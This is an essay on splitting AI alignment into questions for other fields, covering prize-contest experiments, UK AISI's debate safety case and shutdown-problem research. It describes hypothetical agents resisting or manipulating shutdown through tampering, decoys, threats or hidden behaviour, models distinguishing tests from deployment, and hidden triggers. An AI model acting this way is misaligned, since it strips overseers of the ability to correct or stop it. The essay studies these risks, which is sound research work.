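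The question could also be restated too generally, as how to predict a rare event. Seismologists, insurers and doctors would all recognise it, but many of their methods depend on long records of past events, which a developer with a new AI system does not have. Unlike a seismologist, the developer can run the system as often as its budget allows, choose the inputs and inspect the calculations inside. The general version omits these differences, so researchers from other fields would not know which methods they could use.

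A version between these extremes might read as follows:

> For each input, a program gives an output that is either acceptable or unacceptable, and you can check which. You may test the program on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from a distribution P. You may also run it on any inputs you choose and inspect every step of its calculation. Other people will then run it on 10 million inputs from a distribution Q. No input is more than ten times as likely under Q as under P. The problem is to find an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the expected number of unacceptable outputs.

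A statistician can start on this without knowing anything about AI, and would soon find that random testing is not enough. Suppose that all 10,000 tests give acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate under P is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the tests can't rule out lower rates at the 95% level. Under Q, the rate could be ten times higher, or 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Getting that limit down to one expected failure by random testing would take about 300 million tests. A useful solution would therefore have to use the chosen inputs or the program's internal calculations.

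This version also assumes that a fixed factor of ten relates Q to P, which needs checking against the source problem. Since some models can tell tests from real use, real use may include inputs that never appear in the tests. In that case no fixed factor relates Q to P, and the assumption is false. A seeker who includes it only to make the mathematics work has simplified the problem, even though the statement looks abstract. A statistician could easily miss this, having no reason to question the number.

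### Answers known in advance

The antibody contest was easier to set up than this problem would be because the organisers knew the answers. They had made each test sequence themselves, so they knew which three segments it contained, whereas with real antibody genes they would have had no certain record of which segments each cell had used. A computer could score all 654 programs without a biologist reading them, and contestants could see how well a program did and improve it. The organisers could also compare every entry with the existing tools on the same data.

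Researchers could try something similar for rare failures. They could build programs that fail at a known rate, hide the faults, and score solvers on whether their limits on the failure rate are correct and how close those limits are to the true rate. Hacker-Opus shows that faults can be planted in an AI system.

Realistic faults are hard to plant. The antibody organisers could imitate real mutations because researchers had already measured how often they occur. Developers have few or no examples of a failure that happens once in a million tasks, so they can't easily tell whether a planted fault resembles a natural one. Solvers might then learn to recognise the method used to plant the faults. Something like this may have happened even in the antibody contest, where some programs favoured shorter strings from set B because those tended to score well. The organisers could check such a rule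 against real antibody data, but a developer would have no comparable data for a failure that nobody has yet seen.

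## Dividing alignment into questions for different fields

The antibody contest could give every programmer the whole problem because the problem was small. Alignment is too large for that, so a seeker who wants help from several fields first has to decompose it, that is, split it into parts that different people can work on separately.

Some problems split more easily than others. The antibody organisers could have divided the 100,000 sequences among 100 people, because the answer for one sequence doesn't depend on the answer for another. But they couldn't have had three people work separately on the A, B and C strings of a single sequence. A letter near a join might belong to either of the strings beside it, so each person's answer would limit the others'.

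A problem splits cleanly when one person can solve a part, and another can check the solution, without either knowing how the other parts were solved. Simon argued in 1962 that most complex problems split only partly. The usual remedy is to fix in advance whatever the parts share. For example, one firm can make lamps and another light bulbs because a standard sets the size of the socket. Engineers call such a standard a design rule. Its disadvantage is that it excludes solutions that require changing both parts together.

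In alignment, the parts often share an assumption. For example, one researcher might design a training method that works as long as somebody else can find a model's hidden faults. If nobody can find all of them, the training method may be useless even though the researcher made no mistake.

### NASA's robot arm

Between 2018 and 2019, researchers at George Washington University worked with NASA to test what happens when a seeker divides the same problem in different ways. *Linking solver characteristics, solving processes and solution attributes* (Szajnfarber, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. The problem was to design an arm for Astrobee, a robot that floats around inside the International Space Station. The arm had to hold on to a handrail, which would save power and give the robot's cameras a steady view. NASA's own engineers were already designing one, so the researchers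 could compare the outsiders' designs with theirs.

The researchers first rewrote NASA's requirements. They spelled out limits that space engineers take for granted, such as those on debris and on materials that give off gas. They simplified the shape of the attachment so that nobody would need expensive design software, and they defined the space in which the arm had to work so that solvers could ignore how Astrobee moved into position. Because these changes made the problem somewhat different from NASA's, the researchers had to produce a version of NASA's design that met the new requirements for a fair comparison.

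They then divided the problem in four ways and ran a separate prize contest for each part on Freelancer.com, a website that connects people with paid tasks. One division separated the arm from the gripper at the wrist, and another split the arm just below the shoulder. A third divided the work by engineering discipline into mechanics, electronics and software. The last consisted of eight small problems that people outside robotics might already know how to solve. For example, a materials scientist might know how to make a gripper surface that doesn't slip.

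With the undivided arm, this made 17 contests. The researchers tracked 16,249 potential solvers, of whom 6,219 started on a problem and 147 submitted a total of 263 designs. They rated a design as detailed if it specified every component. The totals for each division, added up from the researchers' figures for the 17 contests, are:

| How the researchers divided the arm | Contests | Total prizes | Designs submitted | Rated detailed |
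|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | $5,000 | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| At the wrist | 2 | $5,500 | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| Below the shoulder | 2 | $5,500 | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| By discipline | 4 | $7,500 | 47 | 20 (43%) |
| Parts chosen for outsiders | 8 | $2,500 | 133 | 80 (60%) |

The eight small contests offered half as much money as the single large one and attracted almost five times as many designs. Dividing the arm into two parts didn't help on either measure. This suggests that making a problem smaller does little by itself, and that each part has to match something people already know how to do. But the contests also differed in length and timing, and designing a clamp in detail takes much less work than designing a whole arm, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the solvers were better.

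Dividing the arm also changed what counted as success. Freelancer's *NASA Contest* notice for the whole arm offers the prize for the lightest feasible design, while its notice for the software that positions the arm offers the prize for the lowest cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A program could win that contest even if it worked only with a heavier arm. The experiment scored each part separately, so it can't show whether the winning parts would have made a good arm together.

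The researchers spent about a day judging each design, and the one with the best claimed score was rarely both credible and feasible. *Does Open Innovation Open Doors for Underrepresented Groups* (Topcu, Zhang and Szajnfarber, 2023) reports that 85 of the 9,215 people who registered submitted high-quality designs, many of them better than NASA's own. More than half of the 85 had less than five years of professional experience, and about a fifth had only a high school education.

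### Matching parts to solvers

Members of the same research group, Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf (2022), used a simulation of golf in *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework* to study who should work on which part. They chose golf because its parts clearly depend on each other. Where the first shot lands determines how difficult the next one is. They divided each hole into up to three parts: the drive from the tee, the approach along the fairway and the putting on the green.

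The simulation had three types of player. Professionals are good at every part of the game. Specialists hit very long drives but otherwise play like amateurs. Amateurs are weaker and less consistent, but the seeker can run a tournament of 100 amateurs and use only the best result.

When each player had to play the entire hole, the professional always came out ahead, even against the best of 10,000 amateurs. But when the hole was divided, the best combination gave the drive to a specialist and the rest to an amateur tournament, and it scored 29% better than the professional. Of the 48 combinations of division and player, three beat the professional on score, cost and reliance on professionals. Szajnfarber and colleagues say that 51% were worse on all measures. This presumably means score and cost, because no combination could rely on professionals more than a professional playing alone.

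Amateurs benefited from the division because the seeker could choose the best result after each part. Suppose an amateur golfer hits a brilliant shot once in 20 attempts. Among 100 amateurs, at least one will almost certainly hit a brilliant drive, but the chance that any of them hits two brilliant shots in a row is about 22%. If the seeker can pick the best drive and let everyone continue from there, the two brilliant shots can come from different people.

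Professionals also did worse when the hole was divided between the drive and the approach. A professional who plays the whole hole can aim the drive at a spot that makes the next shot easier, but can't plan this way if someone else takes that shot. Results also suffered because the seeker always passed on the ball closest to the hole, even if another ball was nearly as close and had taken fewer strokes. A better rule would count the strokes as well, but the seeker would have to track every ball, and in the simulation this cost so much that fewer combinations beat the professional on all three measures.

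Szajnfarber and colleagues concluded from the simulation that a seeker should separate out any part of a problem that matches an established speciality in another field, and should consider tournaments for parts where good answers could take many forms and beginners can contribute. They applied the first lesson to the robot arm and, like the organisers of the contests, suggested giving the gripper's surface to materials scientists.

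The first lesson is more useful for alignment, because a tournament works only if the seeker can easily recognise the best entry. Szajnfarber and colleagues also concede that the simulation may overestimate what crowds can contribute, since almost every golfer eventually gets the ball into the hole, while many attempts at innovation fail. When they assumed that amateurs played the approach much worse, no combination beat the professional on every measure.

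### Working without the context

Someone who takes over part of an argument may need to know much more than a golfer who takes over halfway down the fairway and can see the ball and the hole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied how well people can do complicated thinking when each sees only a small piece of the task.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. They caught some of the arguments for false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

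Small errors would matter more in a longer argument. If people judge each step correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only about 35% of the time.

Ought's participants had much less context than a mathematician who spends a year on one well-stated question, so the experiment is stronger evidence against dividing a task into tiny pieces than against giving whole questions to specialists. But specialists can also lack context. Topcu and colleagues note that solvers from distant fields often don't know enough about the seeker's situation to connect their solutions to the seeker's needs. For example, a mathematician who doesn't know what a theorem is for might add an assumption that makes the proof easier but the result useless.

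### A safety case with gaps

The largest current attempt to divide alignment between fields is the research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team. The team organises its questions around safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case sketch has the same structure but leaves gaps where nobody yet has the evidence or the argument. The team draws its questions for other fields from these gaps.

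One reason UK AISI gives for dividing alignment this way is that researchers in a single field find it hard to see which work would help most, because that depends on what others are doing. They therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much to the whole argument.

The team's first sketch is about training an AI system to be honest through debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and are rewarded for winning. UK AISI chose honesty because many of the ways in which a misaligned system could do serious harm involve deception, and because honesty is easier to define than most other aspects of alignment. A developer using debate would have to defend four claims:

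1. The training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the systems play it well enough.
3. The system will behave similarly once people start using it.
4. Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

Each claim needs different expertise. The second is mostly mathematical. UK AISI hopes to support it with what it calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system with a specified property given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. The proof would not show that any real training run gets that far, so the developer would still need evidence for the first claim. That evidence might come from learning theory, which studies what systems can learn from data, or from examining the model's internals.

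Different people can work on the four claims, but the claims depend on each other. A guarantee of this kind would usually allow a small error rate. Ten random mistakes in ten million answers might do little harm. But UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where to make its mistakes, and ten chosen mistakes could include a critical security review. Whether the fourth claim is true therefore depends on whether training has produced a system that would choose its mistakes this way.

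UK AISI says most of its questions are modular, meaning that people can understand them without knowing the whole safety case and work on them without waiting for progress on the others. This may well be true of the research, but someone still has to check that the answers fit together.

### Following one gap down to a specialist

The third claim, that the system will behave similarly once people use it, could be false if a model behaves well during training but badly on some rare input. UK AISI calls the problem of finding such inputs "eliciting bad contexts" and treats it as a separate question. Researchers who study the inside of models can then look for these inputs without having to explain everything a network does. Those who work on oversight can focus on their own part and assume that others will find the bad inputs.

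The problem is still too vague to give to a specialist in another field. Among other suggestions, UK AISI proposes the more specific question of what change in the training data would produce a particular change in the model's behaviour. The team thinks singular learning theory could help answer this. It is a mathematical theory of learning for models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. One of its tools, the susceptibility, measures how strongly a model responds to a small change in its data.

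In a simplified version of the learning theorist's question, a share h of the training data comes from a new source E and the rest from the original source. Let B(h) be the average amount of bad behaviour, on some agreed measure, in models trained on this mixture. The susceptibility to E is the slope of B at h = 0. If B rises from 0 to 0.02 when h rises from 0 to 0.001, the slope is about 20, so a little of E has a large effect. The theorist can look for the sources with the steepest slopes, and inputs like theirs would be good candidates for testing.

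A learning theorist can work on this question without reading the debate sketch. But an answer would not fully establish the third claim, because the slope measures only the effect of small changes in the data. A model with a hidden trigger might barely respond to any source except one that contains the trigger, and the researchers might never think to try that source. Someone who understands both the theory and the safety case would have to decide how much the answer supports the claim.

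### How sharply each question is put

UK AISI's agenda invites complexity theorists, game theorists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers, among others, to work on its questions. It doesn't always say which question belongs to which field, but a rough matching is possible:

| Field | An example of what UK AISI asks | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Are there kinds of program in which people can efficiently detect hidden triggers, although nobody can efficiently learn the programs from examples? | A proof or a disproof |
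| Learning theory | When can we expect training to reach the outcome that the theory predicts, even if the system avoids exploring some options? | A theorem, but its conditions are still open |
| Game theory and economics | How can we stop a system from choosing, among many acceptable answers, one that serves a hidden aim? | A definition of the goal, then a method |
| Cognitive science | How should people judge the parts of an argument during training? | An experiment comparing designs |
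| Machine learning | Do dishonest arguments that are too complicated to refute appear in real AI debates? | A dataset that shows how often they do |
| Any field that can help | How does honesty differ from giving correct answers? | A definition, with no agreed test of whether it is right |

The question for complexity theorists is the most precisely stated. It is a formal conjecture published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, and a complexity theorist could work on it for months without needing an opinion about AI.

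An economist has to do more before starting. When someone asks an AI system for code, a huge number of programs would satisfy the request, and the system could choose one that is easy to attack later. An economist might recognise this as a problem of incomplete contracts, in which one party decides whatever the contract leaves open. UK AISI wants the system to choose among acceptable programs with "the right kind of randomness", and part of the task is to work out what that means. An economist could propose a definition, but UK AISI has not said how it would judge it.

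The questions for cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers are in between. These researchers can run an experiment once they have chosen the tasks and measures, but those choices may determine the result. For example, judges who do well on arguments about film reviews might do badly on arguments about computer security.

UK AISI says that some fields in its list of priority areas have more detailed questions than others mostly because the team and its collaborators have concentrated on those fields so far. These fields aren't necessarily more important, but they may receive more attention because researchers will probably find it easier to write proposals for detailed questions.

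The team has also shown how a vague question can become sharper, as with the problem of judges who make consistent errors on certain topics. A commenter on the online version of the agenda objected that almost any error looks systematic if described in enough detail, and that the problem could therefore grow to include all of alignment.

The team replied with a narrower version, which assumes that the judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The theorist then has to design a debate that flags the final answer as uncertain whenever errors on that fraction could reverse it. If the fraction were 1% and an answer depended on 1,000 equally likely judgements, the answer would have to stay the same if any ten of them were wrong. An answer that depended on one crucial judgement would fail this test. The team admits that this is still a big assumption about people, but a theorist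 can work with it.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays people to work on these questions through a fund called the Alignment Project. Applicants can propose work on questions not on its list, provided it addresses the risks from misaligned AI. In March 2026 the fund was closed to applications, and UK AISI expected to reopen it in the summer.

To measure whether dividing alignment in this way works, it would be better to count the grant recipients who are new to the subject and check whether their results fill gaps in a safety case than to count grants. Experienced alignment researchers could win most of the money and do excellent work, but they would not need the questions translated for them. Checking the results could take years, because a theorem may fill a gap in a safety case sketch that researchers later abandon.

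### Choosing where to divide the problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people are good at this kind of division. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), he argues that the hard part is finding a good way to split a problem. People tend to choose parts that seem natural and discover later that the parts interact. Finding a better division requires understanding the problem's structure, which may be most of the work of solving it.

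Wentworth was mainly criticising proposals to solve hard problems by passing small pieces to many people or AI systems, so his argument doesn't apply directly to a fund for specialists. A specialist with a substantial question can notice that it is badly posed and say so, which Ought's participants had little chance to do. But his point about choosing how to divide the problem does apply. UK AISI's first sketch assumes that debate is a promising way to make AI systems honest. If it isn't, even good answers to some of the sketch's questions will be much less valuable.

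The commenter on UK AISI's agenda doesn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the agenda's questions would be useful for other methods. The team agreed that this was important and gave the example of systems that avoid exploring some options during training, which could also happen in other kinds of training. UK AISI could test which questions apply to other methods by writing safety case sketches for several methods and seeing which gaps appear in more than one, as NASA and its partners tried several divisions of the same arm. The team already plans to sketch safety cases for using AI systems to do alignment research. A question that appears in both those sketches and the debate sketches would be a safer choice for a specialist than one that matters only if debate works.

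## Switching a system off as a problem in game theory and decision theory

The worry that a system might resist being switched off by its operators has been reformulated for other fields more fully than most of UK AISI's questions. Researchers have restated it as a game that an economist can solve with pen and paper, and as a set of theorems whose assumptions a philosopher can challenge one at a time. Both restatements respond to the workshop paper *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015).

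All of this work describes machines as wanting, preferring or believing things. These words are shorthand for how a machine chooses, and the mathematics does not require that a machine literally wants, prefers or believes anything.

### The first version

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They chose shutdown as the simplest kind of correction because they wanted a small formal model in which to study correction in general. They didn't expect anyone to fit real machines with the buttons they describe.

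The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. The programmers have one function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that:

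1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down after a press is worth 2. A press then lowers the agent's utility by 8, so it will try to prevent one. If shutting down is worth 50 instead, the agent will try to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it may do something alarming so that the programmers press it. Setting both values to 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery that makes its normal work worth 1,000, it will try to prevent a press again.

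Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, had a remedy called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward for shutting down. In the version that the paper examines, an agent that takes a first action a receives U_S plus a correction f(a) after a press, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E stands for expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down after a press, because the correction doesn't depend on its last action.

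However, such an agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If software that stops the machinery after a press takes even slightly more effort to write, the agent won't write it, which violates the fourth condition.

It also has an incentive to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails. The agent judges its actions only by the cases in which nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, the coin shows heads in all of those cases, so the agent values building the arm at 10. A more powerful agent could commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing outcome, so that people would shut it down.

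Soares and colleagues left the problem open and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility functions. Their list still gave other people specific conditions to try to meet. In *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a forum post about a 2019 paper of his, Koen Holtman describes constructing an agent and proving that it satisfies the five conditions and a sixth under certain boundary conditions.

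### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. The human can tell whether she would like the result, but she can't write her preferences down fully, so the robot has only a probability distribution for U. It moves first and has three options:

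- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if U is above zero, so deferring is worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

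E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Decision theorists will recognise the reasoning. Free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation, and here the human's choice reveals whether U is above or below zero.

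For example, suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

This depends on the human's reasons for using the switch. If the robot treated a press as a random event, like a lightning strike, deferring would be worth only some fixed fraction of U, and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. The 2015 model doesn't connect a press to what the programmers want, so its agent can't learn anything about their preferences from one.

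### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If e is 0.4 or higher, this is no more than the 2 that the robot gets from acting. The robot will therefore ignore a human who errs 45% of the time, even though she does better than a coin flip.

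The same calculation works for any probability p that the action is good. Deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot prefers deferring to acting only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler, alone, to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

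They also analysed a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how sharply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer if it is unsure how good the action is (a large σ²) and the human responds to what is good for her (a large π′). It has less reason to defer if it expects the action to be very good or very bad (a large |μ|) and expects her to overrule it (a large Pr(C)).

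### The objection from certainty

The incentive to defer disappears when the robot becomes certain. If p is 1, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes the robot bypass the switch. If the human never errs, the robot has no preference between acting and deferring. This is worrying because a machine usually becomes more certain as it learns, so it might accept supervision while it is weak and reject it later. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human sends the robot information about her preferences, similarly shows that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

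Designers could keep the machine uncertain so that it defers to people, but a machine that is too unsure of what they want isn't much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot would produce for customers with different tastes, and found that it produced the most when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less certain strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered its value, more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance deference against usefulness. A company that competes on usefulness would have no obvious reason to err on the side of safety.

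A better reply is that the robot can know exactly what the human wants and still be uncertain about U, because she may know facts that it doesn't. A cleaning robot may be sure that its owner hates floods but not know that a pipe has burst. The robot then has a reason to defer as long as people know things that it can't observe.

This helps less when the robot also knows things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has an example in which a computer's owner wants an AI agent to delete some files. The owner knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has a program that works on only one of them, and it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

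| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the agent always asks before running the program, the owner has to guess which program it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, she knows that any question is about a modern program and can always answer correctly, which raises the average to 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses a perfectly rational owner half of the time. If the agent could tell her which program it had, always asking would give an average payoff of 2, so in this example better communication restores the incentive to defer.

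The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues had raised this problem a year earlier, with the example of a machine whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants give more satisfaction, and it will accept evidence on that. But it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximise. This objection seems to me the most damaging, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave it to future work on machines with mistaken models.

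They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes a machine that tries to do what is good for people. Thornley (2024) doesn't assume this in *The shutdown problem*, because he thinks developers may fail to build such a machine. He wrote the paper, which grew out of a prize contest entry, for philosophers and decision theorists. In it, he asks which kinds of agent will leave a shutdown button alone.

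The agent has three actions. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability g. The agent can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. After a press, the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it carries on. Thornley assumes six conditions on how it chooses:

- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
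- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to judge its actions now.
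- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

The First Theorem is that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers carrying on, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers shutting down. If an agent that prefers carrying on lowers the probability of a press from 50% to 10%, it moves 40 percentage points of probability from the outcome it likes less to the one it likes more. By Better Chances, the agent wants this, and no other condition gives it a reason to hold back.

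The agent will therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent is unlikely to meet this condition. The theorem keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life, because it prefers four facts to three in a short life. By the same reasoning, each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life. The agent can therefore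 be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it will want to influence the shutdown button.

Tampering takes time and resources, and the Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to do it. Suppose that the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that it places no value on an extra day on which it finds nothing. If it expects a press tonight, it can find 50 facts today and shut down, or spend today preventing the press and find 101 facts tomorrow. It will choose the second plan. More patient agents will give up more, but impatient agents aren't much use for long tasks.

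Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last of the six conditions. Thornley doubts this would work reliably. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, make threats, hide its behaviour or persuade someone that pressing the real button would be a mistake. Developers can train against each method they think of, but they can't yet tell whether the agent has learned a general dislike of tampering or a list of forbidden methods. The dislike may also be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

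### What philosophers can do with the theorems

An agent that is sure to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley therefore looks for a solution by asking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help keep the agent shutdownable. In his first pass, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

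Philosophers have argued for decades about whether rational people must satisfy conditions like Transitivity and Completeness. Thornley asks them to use the same skills to work out which conditions people should want artificial agents to satisfy, a project he calls constructive decision theory. He thinks they should take up the shutdown problem because it is important and interesting, and because he expects the solution to consist of conditions on preferences and a proof that agents that meet them are shutdownable, which is work philosophers know how to do. Machine learning engineers would then help design the training.

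Some philosophers have responded in the volume of *Philosophical Studies* that contains Thornley's paper. Sven Neth criticises the off-switch approach, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent that wants to be off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) explains that such an agent would push its own shutdown button if it ever escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson don't think the problem is very serious.

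Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's mathematics but questions what it implies about catastrophes. He gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but would rather drop it if its owner says so. In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and after receiving it, an agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering.

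This brings back the reasoning of the off-switch game and some of its assumptions, since the agent has to care what people want. Thornley argues that it will be hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of this and still heed an urgent warning. They disagree about how badly training might fail, which neither the theorem nor the dog example can settle.

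### An agent with no preference about how long it lives

Thornley proposes giving up the Completeness condition. An agent can then have no preference between two options even though it doesn't consider them exactly equal. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after the law firm offers another £100. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra £100 would have made them prefer law. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

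Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences between lives of the same length. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four in a short life, and likewise in a long one, but would have no preference between any short life and any long one. The Second Theorem doesn't apply to this agent, so it can be discriminating without caring about the button.

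Such an agent also has a reason not to give up anything it values to influence its shutdown. Suppose it had to give up one fact to prevent the button from being pressed. Whether its life then turned out to be short or long, it would have one fact fewer than it could have had in a life of that length. But if the agent could block the button without giving anything up, this argument would not apply, and POST alone would give it no reason to refrain.

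Thornley and several colleagues have tested whether training can produce agents like this. Their method, DReST, reduces the agent's reward each time it chooses a length that it has recently chosen. In a simplified version, an agent plays the same game twice without knowing which round it is in. A perfect score is worth 1 at either length, but the reward halves if the agent repeats a length. An agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. One that chooses at random repeats itself half the time, so it earns 1.75 on average. The agent therefore does best by choosing the length at random and playing as well as it can within that length.

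*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiments, which used simple agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay the end of the game. The researchers measured whether the agents were neutral and useful. An agent is neutral if it chooses evenly between the available game lengths, and useful if it collects a large share of the coins it could have collected in the length it chose. The agents learned to be both.

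Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On test problems, their grid agents scored 11% or 17% higher for usefulness than agents with ordinary training, depending on the learning algorithm. The team also fine-tuned language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then put them in an unfamiliar situation where they could pay to influence when they would shut down. According to the team's summary of the results, all four models paid less often than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 5 to 20 percentage points. When there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the difference was 17 to 27 points.

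These results are encouraging because the models behaved roughly as the theory predicts in a setting they hadn't been trained on. But the models were small, the choices were artificial, and a reduction doesn't mean the models stopped paying altogether. The experiments also don't show what would happen if a capable model found a way to avoid shutdown that its developers had not thought of, which was Thornley's reason for distrusting other kinds of training.

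Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. In one of his examples, an agent on a grid can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that lengthens the game and collect two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it half of the time and averages 1.5 coins, but it counts as perfectly useful because the measure compares it only with agents that played for the same length of time. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average about 50. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will have more money if he hasn't paid, whether or not he ends up in jail.

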